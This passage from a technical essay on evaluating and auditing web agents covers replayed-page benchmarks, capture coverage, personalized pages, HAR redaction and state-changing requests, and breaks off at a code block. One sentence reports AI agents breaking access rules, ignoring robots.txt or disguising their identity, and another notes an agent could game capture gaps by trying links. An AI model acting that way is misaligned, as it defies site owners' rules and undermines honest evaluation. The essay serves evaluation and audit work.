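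For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions and demonstrate, with keyboard and mouse, how to answer them on real websites. They cached the HTTP traffic to create an offline approximation of each site and trained agents on the resulting tasks. Kar and colleagues point out that the tasks were small and simple.

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a Playwright-based tool to record paid workers demonstrating tasks on real websites. The tasks averaged 7.3 actions each. The collection includes MHTML files, DOM snapshots, HAR files and traces of the whole interaction. Deng and colleagues suggested that the network traffic might later allow some replay and exploration, but they tested models more simply, by scoring one step at a time.

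Suppose a worker found the cheapest boots by searching, filtering by size 42, sorting by price and opening the first result. To test the third step, the benchmark gives the model the task, the page as it looked after the worker had filtered it, and the worker's first two actions. The model then chooses an element and an operation, such as a click. If *g* is the task, *o*ᵢ the recorded page, *a*ᵢ the worker's action and π the model's choice, then

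scoreᵢ = 1 if π(*g*, *o*ᵢ, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁) = *a*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't include the model's earlier choices. If the model picks the wrong filter at step two, it still starts step three on the worker's page. The benchmark never has to load a page after the model clicks, so there can't be a missing response. Four snapshots are enough for a four-step task, however many links each page contains.

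For the same reason, this method can't test whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Deng and colleagues also removed unnecessary steps from the demonstrations, including those that closed pop-ups. A model could therefore score well without having to deal with pop-ups, which are a common cause of failure on live sites.

Step scoring can also penalize a sensible action. A model that sorts by price before it filters by size would reach the same boots, but its second step would count as wrong. Deng and colleagues allow for equivalent elements on the same page, but they acknowledge that a task fails as soon as the model takes an action that nobody recorded, even if that route would have worked.

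Their best model on websites that also appeared in its training data got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks. If every task had 7.3 steps and each succeeded independently, the expected figure would be even lower:

0.52⁷·³ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

The successes were probably concentrated in short or easy tasks. Today's models are much stronger, but the step score still doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake, and every alternative route still counts as a failure in the whole-task score.

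### Letting the agent act on an archived page

In *WARC-Bench*, Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) let agents click and type on replayed pages and then checked the result. They recorded 29 real websites, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth, and had a language model create 62 artificial ones. Their evaluation set has 438 tasks. The 200 tasks for the final test all use real sites, while the 238 for development include 60 on real sites and 178 on artificial ones.

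Each environment is a single WARC file with a starting address and, optionally, the time of the capture. A replay program serves the file to a Chromium browser that the agent controls, so nothing the agent does reaches the real website. Every run gets a fresh copy, which keeps one agent's actions from affecting another's. A researcher can add an environment just by recording another site.

The tasks are short, such as choosing dates in a calendar, showing only the open support tickets, or finding a figure in a table. A person can complete each one in 1 to 20 actions. Short tasks suit web archives, probably because scripts already loaded in the browser can handle many of the interactions. For example, a calendar can often move to the next month without a request to the server.

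A program checks each result in one of four ways. It can run JavaScript on the final page, for instance to test whether a slider is set to 4. It can also compare the page's address, a text answer or a JSON answer with the expected value. In one JSON task, the agent has to report a total towing fee of 657. None of these checks depends on the steps the agent took, so it would pass whether it sorted the boots first or filtered them first.

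| | 60 real development tasks | 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 87.1% | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.7% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 9.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.0 had the top test score on *WARC-Bench* in 2025, at 64.8%. Neither the project page by Srivastava and colleagues nor the 2026 conference version of the paper reports a higher score. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations of models since, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how current agents perform.

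The 64.8% is not comparable with the human score of 87.1%, because people attempted only the 60 real development tasks. On those tasks, the best model was about three tasks behind them. Every model in the study did worse on the test set than on the real development tasks, and people might have too. Some human answers failed because their format was slightly wrong, so even someone who read every page correctly might not score 100%.

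Frozen pages make it easier to tell why two agents score differently. Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored 64.8% with a simple control program that the researchers wrote, but 47.2% with Anthropic's computer-use agent. On live sites, some of that gap might have come from changes to the pages between the two tests. Here both versions worked from the same recordings, so the gap almost certainly came from the prompts, the available actions or other parts of the control program.

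Results on these short tasks also seem to predict results on longer ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tested six models on WebArena, where agents complete longer tasks on self-hosted websites. The models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, except for two that were only one percentage point apart on WARC-Bench. But six models are a small sample, and the researchers had trained two of them on similar short tasks.

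### What the archive files could not do

Srivastava and colleagues report that their replay program displays an error if an agent's action needs something that is missing from the recording and that the stored scripts can't produce. A failed task can therefore mean that the agent made a mistake or that the recording had a gap, and the final check can't distinguish between the two.

Websites that use Cloudflare or otherwise block robots often can't be archived at all. The benchmark's 29 real sites are ones the researchers could record, so it probably contains too few sites with strong bot protection. An agent that does well on the benchmark might still fail at a shop that shows it a CAPTCHA.

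Some stored addresses contain timestamps, random numbers or session numbers, which need the matching rules described earlier. If a rule is wrong, two agents that make the same choice could receive different pages, and the benchmark would lose its main advantage.

### Recording the obstacles themselves

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately recorded blocked pages, which are usually a nuisance for benchmark designers. Their replay suite contains 180 real access barriers on 121 hosts, with 20 from each of nine families. The families include deleted pages, login walls, paywalls, human-verification puzzles and overloaded servers. They requested and captured each target page once, in October 2026.

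In each task, a user gives the agent a link to a blocked page and asks for something on it. The agent might find a free preprint of a paywalled article or an archived copy of a deleted page. It should tell the user if it used a different version, or if it can't answer because no acceptable source exists. The suite returns the recorded responses at their original addresses. It also supplies an imitation web archive and each site's robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch.

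A live test of this kind would be very hard to repeat, because an overloaded server may recover within a minute and a website may show a puzzle to one agent but not the next. The replay suite presents every agent with the same barrier, which stays in place however often the agent retries.

Thirteen models, many of them small or inexpensive, succeeded on 63.4% of the recorded barriers on average. Liu and colleagues also built a sandbox of invented websites, where the average success rate was 43.7% with barriers and 89.4% without them. The 89.4% isn't a baseline for the replay suite, because the tasks are different. Liu and colleagues say the sandbox was harder partly because its search engine was designed to rank misleading pages highly, while in the replay suite, searching for the title was sometimes enough to find a real alternative.

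The agents broke access rules in 17.7% of runs on the recorded barriers and 11.0% in the sandbox, for instance by ignoring robots.txt or disguising their identity. Agents may break rules more often when they face real barriers than invented ones, although the difference in tasks could also explain some of the gap.

The suite can supply only the alternatives that somebody captured, so an agent presumably can't use a legitimate source that the researchers missed, even though that source might have worked on the live web.

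### The coverage problem

This is a general difficulty with captured pages. Re-running logged actions requires only the responses that the browser received the first time, but an agent that chooses afresh may leave the recorded path. If every page has *b* links and the agent clicks *d* times, the number of possible paths is

*b*ᵈ, so 20³ = 8,000 for three clicks on pages with 20 links each.

A fourth click raises this to 160,000. The number of different pages is smaller, since a shop repeats the same menu on every page and many paths lead to the same place. But forms add possibilities that counting links misses. If the boot shop offers ten sizes, six colours and four sort orders, a single search term can produce 240 different lists, and the agent can type any search term.

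Even an agent that usually makes the recorded choice will often leave the path. If it does so with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the others, it follows all 12 steps of the boots session with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

Some departures from the recorded session are harmless, such as opening a menu, which needs no new response, or going back to a page the agent has already visited. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes coverage as depending on both the captured content and what the replay program can do with it.

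Recording more sessions helps, but each new one adds less, because many follow the same popular routes. Kar and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent had completed from stored responses, so each task has at least one working route, but other sensible routes may still fail. Public archives have the same gaps, and *TimeWarp* adds that the Wayback Machine limits request rates, which rules out large parallel tests.

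Gaps in a capture can lower or raise an agent's score. Suppose a capture contains only one route to a pair of boots, and 30% of capable agents would take another. If those agents can't return to the recorded route, the group will score only 70%, even if every agent in it would have found the boots on the live site. The test then partly measures how closely an agent's choices match those of whoever made the recording.

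An agent could also benefit from the gaps. If only one of 20 links on a page works, the agent can find the recorded route by trying links until one opens, without understanding the task. A benchmark designer can look for both effects by logging every missing response and reading the runs that had one.

A rebuilt site is a working copy of the original with its own server program and database, so it can respond to requests that nobody recorded. Xie and colleagues build such copies automatically, but a copy's response to an unrecorded request may differ from the original site's.

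### The case for live testing

The coverage problem is the best argument for testing agents on the live web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) argues that cached copies severely restrict an agent's freedom to explore. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that snapshots poorly test whether an agent copes with change, and offers 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites instead. Even the *Mind2Web* team released a version for live sites in March 2025.

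Akkil and colleagues also argue that test environments often lack awkward features of live sites, such as endless scrolling, embedded frames and canvases. This is a fair criticism of invented websites, but it is less convincing against WARC captures, which contain the real site's scripts, including those that run its calendar or endless scrolling.

Live testing also has serious problems, many of which Akkil and colleagues document. They examined WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of which had passed. Some researchers moved the dates forward by eight months, and many didn't explain what they had done. A later date can make a task longer because the agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. On a captured page, a fixed date can remain usable if the replay also fixes the browser's clock.

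Location and judging cause further differences. ESPN's site may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's country, and many published studies don't state where they ran their agents. Akkil and colleagues also cite Xue and colleagues, who found that automatic judges disagreed with human annotators on 20% to 40% of WebVoyager results.

To reduce these problems, Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark. Their version names the website the agent must use and calculates dates from the day of the test, so a hotel booking might always start 20 days ahead. OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. The revised tasks, the stricter judging, changes to the websites or changes to Operator could each explain part of the gap. Nobody can run the new version of Operator on the old pages to find out which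 matters most, as a capture would have allowed.

Dong and colleagues plan to replace obsolete tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps a live benchmark usable, but agents tested a year apart will have faced some different tasks and pages.

Captured pages are better than live sites for testing whether a change to an agent has improved it, because the pages are the same before and after. An operator who wants to know how often the agent will succeed for customers next week should test it on live sites, since the agent will encounter new layouts, pop-ups and bot checks when it works for them.

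### What an auditor can use

In an audit, the path is already known. The browser received the responses for all 12 steps of the boots session during the original run, so re-running the logged actions doesn't require the 8,000 other paths. WARC-Bench shows that ordinary archive files can support clicking and typing on complicated real websites. It also gives every run a fresh copy, which would suit repeated replays of one session.

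Benchmarks' automatic checks of the result also work on replayed sessions. A checker could write a short program that looks in every replayed basket for the right product number, size 42 and a price of €79. But the program would pass an agent that had overlooked a cheaper pair, so the checker still has to examine the steps the agent took before it filled the basket.

Dong and colleagues' automatic judge suggests a way to examine those steps. It receives the task, the actions, the final screenshot and the network requests that the agent's clicks triggered, after a program has removed irrelevant requests. These requests can show search terms and filters that a screenshot doesn't. For the boots, a request containing "size=42" would be good evidence that the page had applied the filter, even if the filter menu was closed in the screenshot. The judge's verdicts matched people's in about 90% of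 cases.

AgentHeal's method suggests storing error responses as carefully as successful pages. If an agent reported that it skipped a cheaper offer because the page would not load, a stored error response from that moment would support its explanation, whereas the page might load normally a week later. To check whether the agent respected a site's rules, an operator also needs that day's robots.txt. Browsers don't normally request it when they open a page, so the operator would have to fetch and store it separately.

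Unlike a benchmark designer, an auditor can't avoid sites with bot protection. If the agent got into such a site, the capture will contain the pages it visited, although the bot check may fail during replay.

A wrong product list may do as little harm in a benchmark as in training if every agent sees the same one. So a high score on replayed pages is weak evidence that the pages match what an earlier visitor saw.

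The coverage problem returns when the dispute concerns something the agent never opened. If the cheaper boots were on the second page of results and the agent opened only the first, the capture may not contain them. An operator could have a separate program record the pages one click away from the agent's path. With 12 steps and 20 links per page, that would add at most 240 pages, while recording the pages exactly two clicks away would add up to 4,800. The program would have to run soon after the agent, before prices changed, and avoid links that could alter the basket or log the user out.

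## Can logged-in and personalized pages be reproduced?

A program that goes back to record the second page of boots may not get the page the user would have seen. Without the user's cookies, it looks like a new visitor, and the shop may show different prices or list the boots in a different order.

Many agents work inside their users' accounts. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes how an operator can log in once, save the browser's cookies and local storage (data that a page's scripts keep in the browser between visits), and start later sessions already logged in. The logs of these later sessions contain no login step, although the login can affect every page the agent reads.

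### What makes a page one user's own

A server can base its response on the request and on what it already knows about the visitor:

page = *f*(address, time, rest of the request, server's own records).

A traffic capture contains only some of this information.

| What affects the page | Where it is | Is it in a traffic capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie or access token | Usually request headers | Yes, unless the recording tool removes it |
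| Language and device | Request headers, sometimes cookies | Usually |
| Location | The network address the request comes from | Only if the operator notes it |
| Experiment group | A cookie or the shop's database | Sometimes |
| Purchase history | The shop's database | No |

The capture still contains the page that the shop generated from the user's purchase history, but it may not show why the page came out that way. If the shop lowered the price from €85 to €79 for a returning customer, the response might contain only the €79 price.

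### Two pages under one address

Archive indexes normally list a response by its address and time. Kelly, Brunelle and colleagues showed in *A Method for Identifying Personalized Representations in Web Archives* (2013) that this can put different pages under the same address. They crawled CNN's homepage twice, identifying the crawler once as a desktop browser and once as an iPhone. CNN returned different pages, and the archive had no record of how they were related. NBC News's homepage also varied by location, showing local news to a visitor in Suffolk, Virginia, and New York news to someone browsing anonymously.

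Logging in can change the whole page. *A Framework for Aggregating Private and Public Web Archives* (Kelly, Nelson and Weigle, 2018) gives the example of facebook.com, which is the address of both a user's feed and the login page. Public archives usually have the login page. If a replay program fills gaps from a public archive, a login form could appear in the middle of a session where the agent never saw one.

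Archived Twitter pages show how easily this goes unnoticed. Old Dominion University's web archiving group (WSDL) was building a tool to read follower counts from old Twitter pages when it found many of them in unexpected languages. Its *Cookies Are Why Your Archived Twitter Page Is Not in English* (2018) examined more than 9,000 captures of Barack Obama's page from five archives. The tweets were in English, but only 53% of the captures had English menus and labels. Another 22% had them in Kannada, a language of southern India, and the rest had them in 45 other languages. In the UK Web Archive, only 5% of the captures had English menus.

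The group traced the cause to cookies after considering scripts, caching, and the crawlers' locations and language settings. Twitter's pages linked to versions in 47 languages, and opening one of these links set a cookie that kept later pages in the same language. The crawler followed the links and kept the cookie. Kannada was last on the list, so its cookie stayed in place until the crawler opened another language link. To confirm this, the group had the crawler open Twitter's Arabic homepage and, four seconds later, a profile whose address didn't specify a language, and the profile loaded in Arabic.

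Replay can then combine several of these versions in one page. Alam, Vargas and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of HTTP Cookie Violations in Web Archives*, describe an archived Twitter page that was mostly in Portuguese, with a notification in Urdu and a sidebar block in English. Twitter had used cookies to choose the language, but the replay programs selected stored responses only by address and time. Alam and colleagues call this a cookie violation. It can happen even if the archive saved all the parts within the same minute, so comparing their dates would not reveal it.

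### What else the archive key needs

A server can use HTTP's Vary header to list the request headers that affect its response. Alam and colleagues propose that replay programs use this list when they select a stored response, but Twitter did not include cookies in it, and CNN did not use the header to distinguish its mobile page. Even a correct "Vary: Cookie" doesn't identify which cookie matters, and cookie names don't reliably show this either. Requiring every cookie to match would reject many correct responses, because most cookies don't affect the content.

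An operator that records its own agents has an easier solution, which is to keep each session in a separate capture. The replay program then can't select another visitor's page by mistake. Within a session, the key should still include more than the address and time:

key = (session, login state, method, address and body without volatile parameters, time).

The login state is necessary because the shop's account page may return a login form at 10:11 and the user's orders at 10:12. A new state should also start when the agent switches accounts or changes the language.

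The operator should also record details that the request doesn't contain. Kelly and colleagues' 2013 method adds a WARC metadata record of about 1 kilobyte for each version of a page, with the browser type, network address and location. It also adds menus for switching between versions to a local copy of the Wayback Machine's software. For the boots session, the operator could add an account label and, if a cookie shows it, the experiment group.

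### Replaying pages captured after login

Pages captured after login can often be replayed, because a replay proxy does not check who is making a request. It returns the stored account page even if the user's session ended days ago.

The page's scripts may still check whether the user is logged in. If the agent started from a saved profile with an access token already in local storage, no response in the capture will contain that token. In a fresh browser, the scripts won't find it and may show a login form. The operator can prevent this by saving the cookies and local storage at the start of the session and restoring them before replay.

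In *Webscaper Regression Testing*, a thread on Webrecorder's forum, a developer wanted to replay a program's visits to a website offline, including the login, which the recording tool failed to capture. The reply recommends checking that the tool's options for saving cookies and local storage are on. It adds that Webrecorder generally tries to archive a site after login, to avoid storing credentials.

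Expired tokens can cause a similar failure. Many access tokens contain their own expiry time, which a script can read. In a replay a week later, the script might try to renew the token, and the capture would have no response to that request. Moving cookie dates forward, as mitmproxy does, doesn't change the time inside a token, so the operator has to set the page's clock to the session's date.

### Why logging in again usually fails

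Logging in again repeats the exchange that created the session. On the live site this would at best create a new session, and on captured pages it can fail at several points.

1. **The form.** The shop may put an anti-forgery value into its login form. This is a random string that the browser has to send back, so that another website can't submit the form on the user's behalf. The live shop issues a new value and rejects the old one. The captured form contains the old value, so the replayed request can match, unless a script generates part of it afresh.
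2. **The password.** A careful operator keeps the password out of the log, so a re-run has nothing to type. If the checker enters a placeholder, the request no longer matches the recorded one under a strict rule.
3. **The one-time code.** An authenticator app typically computes a new code every 30 seconds from a shared secret and the current time. The live shop would reject last week's code. A replay proxy returns the stored response if the request contains the recorded code, because it doesn't check whether the code is valid.
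4. **The passkey.** Some sites use a passkey instead of a password. The site sends a random challenge, and the user's device signs it with a private key that the site never receives. The live site sends a new challenge, so the old signature is useless. Offline, the challenge is the old one, but the checker's machine doesn't have the key. An inserted script could supply the recorded signature, but that only imitates the login.

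If the matching rule ignores the password, the proxy returns the same welcome page for any password, so a successful offline login isn't evidence that the password was correct.

Saved logins also stop working on live sites. *Chrome / Chromium Setup*, part of the manual for the open-source archiving program ArchiveBox, tells users to log in again when a site requires it and advises them to open the saved page to check that it doesn't show a login screen. This check is useful because a login page often has status 200, so a program that looks only at status codes would count it as a success.

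Researchers avoid these problems when they control the server. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) recreated the login states on self-hosted websites before each evaluation. *WebHarbor*'s rebuilt sites have 3,518 tasks, 1,117 of which require a login.

### Data that a traffic capture may miss

Some pages receive data over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the browser and the server can both send messages at any time. A tool that stores only HTTP requests and responses may keep the request that opened the connection but not the messages. If the boot shop's HTML contained €85 and a WebSocket message then lowered the price to €79, a replay without that message would still show €85. Even if the recording includes the messages, the replay program has to send them at the right moments, and some may be replies to messages from the browser.

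Other sites, such as encrypted messaging services, send data that scripts decrypt in the browser. The captured text is then unreadable without the key. Saving local storage may not preserve the key, because browsers can hold keys that scripts can use but not export. In both cases, the screenshot and the page listing from the original session may be the only readable evidence of what the agent saw.

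### When somebody steals the capture

Restoring a login requires cookies and tokens that a thief could use to take over the session. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) is the company's account of such a theft at Okta, which provides login services to other businesses. Customers had sent Okta HAR files to help it diagnose faults. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 customers. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers.

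The intruder got in through a service account whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. Okta took two weeks to notice the downloads because opening a file from the general file list created a different log entry than opening it through a support case. Okta then revoked the tokens in the stolen files. It also released an optional feature that makes a customer's administrators log in again whenever their network changes, so a stolen token is less useful on another network.

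An agent's capture can contain more than a session token. *HTTP Archive Files*, a guide for users of the open-source login server Authelia, warns that an exported HAR file may include the username, password and second-factor data. A pywb index can also leak the password, because it includes the bodies of POST requests. Kelly and colleagues point out that even a list of captures can reveal where someone banks.

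### Redaction tools after the theft

Cloudflare, one of the five affected customers, released a free tool that removes session cookies and tokens from HAR files. In *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, Johnson explains that the tool can also remove only part of a token. A JSON Web Token, a common kind of token, consists of readable information and a cryptographic signature. If the signature is removed, a server should reject the token, but a support engineer can still read the information in it.

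Browsers changed as well. Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* requires a setting to be on before a user can export cookies and authorization headers. But people who diagnose faults often need those headers. *What is a HAR file?*, from the data science software company Posit, tells customers how to export the complete file because Posit's engineers usually need it.

In 2026, Cloudflare added a filter for company networks that can block the upload of an unredacted HAR file or send the user to the redaction tool first (*Detect and sanitize HAR files*, 2026). The tool marks the files it has processed, and if somebody edits one afterwards, the filter treats it as unredacted again.

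A file can still contain sensitive data after a few headers are removed. GitLab's *Create HAR files* warns that session tokens may also be in URLs or bodies. Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* says that its automatic tool can miss a password if the field has an unusual name, and recommends searching the redacted file for the password. The tool also leaves information about the user in place, so Okta suggests recording with a test account.

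### Redacting without breaking the replay

Redaction tools for support staff only have to leave a file that people can read, but a file for replay also has to work in a browser. Okta's tool, for example, removes the contents of scripts and stylesheets, so a page that relies on scripts to load its products would be empty.

| Redaction | Effect on replay |
|---|---|
| Remove cookies from requests | Often none. Playwright uses headers only to choose between several matching responses |
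| Remove cookies from responses | Scripts that read a cookie may show a login form or send a different request |
| Remove script contents | Products and menus may not load |
| Remove a token from an address or POST body | Missing response if the page still sends the token |
| Replace the token everywhere with the same stand-in | Requests usually match |

The last method works because pages often copy values from one response into a later request. Suppose the shop's HTML contains the token k9Qx, and a script sends it with each search:

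| Version of the capture | Token in the stored HTML | Stored search request | What the replayed page sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | k9Qx | token=k9Qx&size=42 | token=k9Qx&size=42 |
| Redacted in the request only | k9Qx | token=REMOVED&size=42 | token=k9Qx&size=42, which has no match |
| Consistent stand-in | T1 | token=T1&size=42 | token=T1&size=42 |

HackerNoon's *Harmageddon is cancelled*, about replaying HAR files in Playwright, makes the same point about values that change on every run. Such a value must be the same in all the related requests, or Playwright finds no match. Microsoft's test code, in Debian's *conftest.py*, replaces a real access key for its map service with the fixed text "AzureMapsSubscriptionKey". Azure SDK for Go's *package recording* can instead leave the request body out of the comparison. This would avoid the mismatch in the example but could return the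 wrong product list.

A program can generate stand-ins automatically with a keyed hash:

stand-in(*v*) = first *n* characters of HMAC(*k*, *v*),

where *v* is the original value, *k* is a secret key, and HMAC is a standard function that combines them into a short code. The same value always gets the same stand-in. An ordinary hash without a key is adequate for a long random cookie but not for a six-digit code, because a computer can quickly try all million possibilities.

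The stand-ins also have to be long enough to stay distinct. The chance that at least two of 200 different tokens share a stand-in is about 26% with four hexadecimal characters and negligible with twelve.

Consistent replacement can still fail when a script computes a value from the token. If the script sends a hash of k9Qx, the replayed page will send a hash of T1, which the recording does not contain. The operator would have to recompute the hash or add it to the volatile parameters. The redaction program also has to find encoded copies of a token, since it can look different in an address and in a script.

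Ending the session on the server may be better than redacting the cookie. If the operator logs the agent out as soon as it finishes, and the shop cancels the session on its server, the cookie in the capture becomes useless without any change to the file. This doesn't protect passwords or personal details in the capture, so the operator should start recording after login where possible, encrypt the complete capture, let very few people open it, and give reviewers a redacted copy. The operator should test that copy by replaying it, because the redaction may cause missing responses.

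### Why another account can't settle the price

Webrecorder recommends using dedicated accounts to archive pages behind a login. *Privacy Information in WARC File*, a thread on its forum, explains that a captured page may reveal the account holder's personal details. This is good advice for archiving a site, but it doesn't work for the boots dispute, which is about what one particular customer was offered.

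If an auditor logs in with another account and sees the boots at €85, the user may still have received a €79 offer as a returning customer. If the auditor sees €79, the user's price becomes more plausible but isn't established. Similarly, a €69 offer for the cheaper pair in the auditor's account is not evidence that the agent could have bought that pair for €69.

Experiments make it less likely that two accounts see the same version of a shop. If the shop runs three independent tests that each split visitors evenly into two groups, another account has a one in eight chance of being in the same three groups. Copying the user's language, location and browser would remove some differences, but not those caused by the purchase history in the shop's database.

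Even the user's own account may no longer give the same result. By buying the boots, the user may have lost a new-customer discount or qualified for another one. The shop may also have ended the experiment.

Other accounts are more useful if they check the page at the same time as the agent. An operator could also open the product page in a second browser without logging in, and store the result separately. If the two prices differ, the price probably depends on the visitor. If 20 other accounts all see €79, up to 14% of such accounts could still see a different price, at the 95% confidence limit. This assumes the 20 accounts are a random sample of the shop's customers, which newly created test accounts probably are not.

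The best evidence of this user's price is the shop's response to the agent's logged-in session, together with the agent's page listing from that moment. The shop could also check its records for the price it offered that account.

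## What happens when the agent bought, booked or sent something?

The last action in the boots session was a payment. It created an order, charged the user €79 and reduced the shop's stock by one pair. A request that changes something on the server is called a state-changing request. Making a booking, sending a message and applying for a job also require state-changing requests. So does adding the boots to the basket, although that is easier to undo.

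Repeating a payment request on the live site can place a second order, while a re-run on a capture may display "Order confirmed" even though no order was placed.

### Safe and idempotent requests

An HTTP request method is safe if it only asks the server for information. It is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. The official list of methods, IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), marks GET as safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. Jena and Dalal's draft standard, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), notes that PUT is also idempotent, while POST and PATCH are not.

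| Request to the boot shop | Safe? | Idempotent? | Effect of sending it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET the product page | Yes | Yes | The shop sends the page twice |
| PUT the basket quantity at 1 | No | Yes | The quantity is still 1 |
| DELETE the boots from the basket | No | Yes | The basket still has no boots |
| POST an order | No | No | Possibly two orders |

In mathematics, an operation *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting the quantity to 1 is idempotent, but adding one pair is not, because two clicks on "Add to basket" can leave two pairs in the basket.

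Replaying an idempotent request a week later can still do harm. If the agent set the delivery address with a PUT request, and the user has since moved house and entered a new address, repeating the request would restore the old one. Idempotence only means that repeating a request immediately has no further effect, so it offers no protection if something else has changed in between.

The HTTP method is also an imperfect guide to which steps are risky. Many sites send searches by POST, and IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) describes POST as only potentially unsafe. That draft proposes a method, QUERY, which carries search terms in the body like POST but is explicitly safe and idempotent. With it, a program could tell a search from an order by the method alone. A careless developer can also make an ordinary GET link cancel a booking. An operator should therefore mark steps in a log as state-changing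 based on what they did on that site, and use the method only as a first filter.

### Buying a second pair

Suppose a checker re-runs all 12 logged actions in the user's account, and the saved login and payment card still work. The last click orders the boots again at the new price. The user has paid €79 + €95 = €174 for two pairs and still doesn't know whether the shop had a cheaper pair on 27 November. The user can probably return the boots, but can't take back a message sent twice to an employer.

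Duplicate orders can also happen in the original session. If the shop's reply to an order request times out, the browser can't tell whether the shop processed the order. Sending the request again might create a second one. Jena and Dalal describe a common solution, the idempotency key, which is a unique value that the client creates for one intended action and sends with the request:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
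Host: shop.example
Idempotency-Key: "5d0c2b7e-91f4-4a6d-b3e8-70c14f2a9d65"
Content-Type: application/json

{"sku":"WB-42","qty":1,"total":"79.00"}
```

The server remembers the key, and may also store a checksum of the body. The draft recommends these responses:

| What arrives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process the order |
| The same key and body, after the first order is complete | Return the first order's result again |
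| The same key and body, while the first order is in progress | Return error 409 |
| The same key with a different body | Return error 422 |

Idempotency keys prevent duplicates when a program retries a request, but probably not when somebody re-runs a session. A new click on "Pay" would normally make the shop's page create a new key, and the server would process a new order. Resending the stored request exactly would keep the old key, but servers may delete keys after a time. Jena and Dalal, who drafted a standard for the Idempotency-Key header, also warn that a client can't assume a server will respect the key unless it knows so in advance. Their draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, although payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen use the header, and PayPal has its own version.

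The keys also help when reading a log. If a capture contains two order requests with the same key, the second was probably a retry, and a shop that supports keys should have created one order. Two different keys suggest that the agent clicked twice and may have bought two pairs.

A checker who needs to re-run a purchase on the live site can block the final request. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test agents on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, appointments and job applications, across 144 live platforms. For each task, a person first completed the process and identified the request that would make it final. When the agent sent a matching request, a program copied its contents and blocked it from reaching the server. A language model then judged the run by comparing it with the person's own request and recording.

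The program blocked the right request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary page loads, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, the upper 95% confidence limit. An agent may also take a different route to the checkout than the person did and send a request that doesn't match the person's. Zhang and colleagues promise safety only for the final requests they examined. They excluded tasks with several irreversible steps and payments with no safe point at which to stop.

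For the boots, this method could show which order the logged actions would produce today, but not whether the shop would accept it, because the server never receives the request and so can't check the card or the stock. The earlier steps still reach the live shop, so the re-run might leave a pair of boots in the user's basket.

### A confirmation for the wrong boots

Replaying the purchase against a capture can't create a second order if the proxy has no connection to the live shop, but it can produce a false confirmation. Suppose the original order request contained the product number WB-42 and a random token, and the shop replied "Order 5571 confirmed". During replay, a faulty selector picks size 41, so the browser sends WB-41 and a new token.

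| What the proxy compares | Stored match for the WB-41 order | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Address, method and the whole body | None | An error |
| Address, method and the body without the token | None | An error |
| Address and method only | The WB-42 order | "Order 5571 confirmed" |

The first rule would also reject a correct replay, because the token has changed. The second would accept a correct order and reject the wrong one. Chromium's replay tool ignores request bodies, so it would behave like the third. If the stored confirmation lists the product, the checker might detect that it includes size 42. But many shops show only a thank-you message and an order number, so the page would look exactly as it did in the original session.

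The confirmation appears because the proxy has no stock or orders to check. On the real site, each response depends on the server's records, and a state-changing request also changes those records:

(responseᵢ, *S*ᵢ₊₁) = *F*(requestᵢ, *S*ᵢ),

where *S* stands for the shop's tables of stock, prices, baskets and orders, and *F* for its server program. A capture contains requests and responses but neither *S* nor *F*. The proxy can only look up an old response, so the effects of actions don't accumulate. If the agent removes the boots during replay, the next basket page may still contain them. If the shop had only one pair left, a hundred replays could each appear to buy it.

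A checker can avoid false confirmations by combining the capture with ClawBench's method. The browser repeats the logged actions on the captured pages until it is about to send the order. The proxy then blocks the request, and the checker compares it with the recorded one field by field. A new token is harmless, but a different product number means the replay went wrong before the payment. The checker can open the stored confirmation separately, labeled as the shop's reply to the original request.

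### Checking the recorded request

The capture already contains the original order request, so a checker may not need to repeat the purchase. *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the WebArena benchmark, checks agents in roughly this way. WebArena's self-hosted websites include a shop and a forum, and many of the original checks searched the final page for particular elements. For the revision, researchers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired the checks.

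According to ServiceNow's software guide, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, each run leaves two files. One contains the agent's answer, including whether the agent was retrieving information, navigating or changing something. The other is a HAR file of the browser's traffic. Scoring needs only these files, so anyone who has them can rescore an old run without the website.

According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that change something typically require checking the network traffic as well as the agent's answer. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* describes the program that checks the traffic. It looks for requests with the expected address and headers, then compares their method, parameters and response status with the expected values. It can ignore specified address parameters, such as timestamps.

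A check for the boots order might look like this:

```
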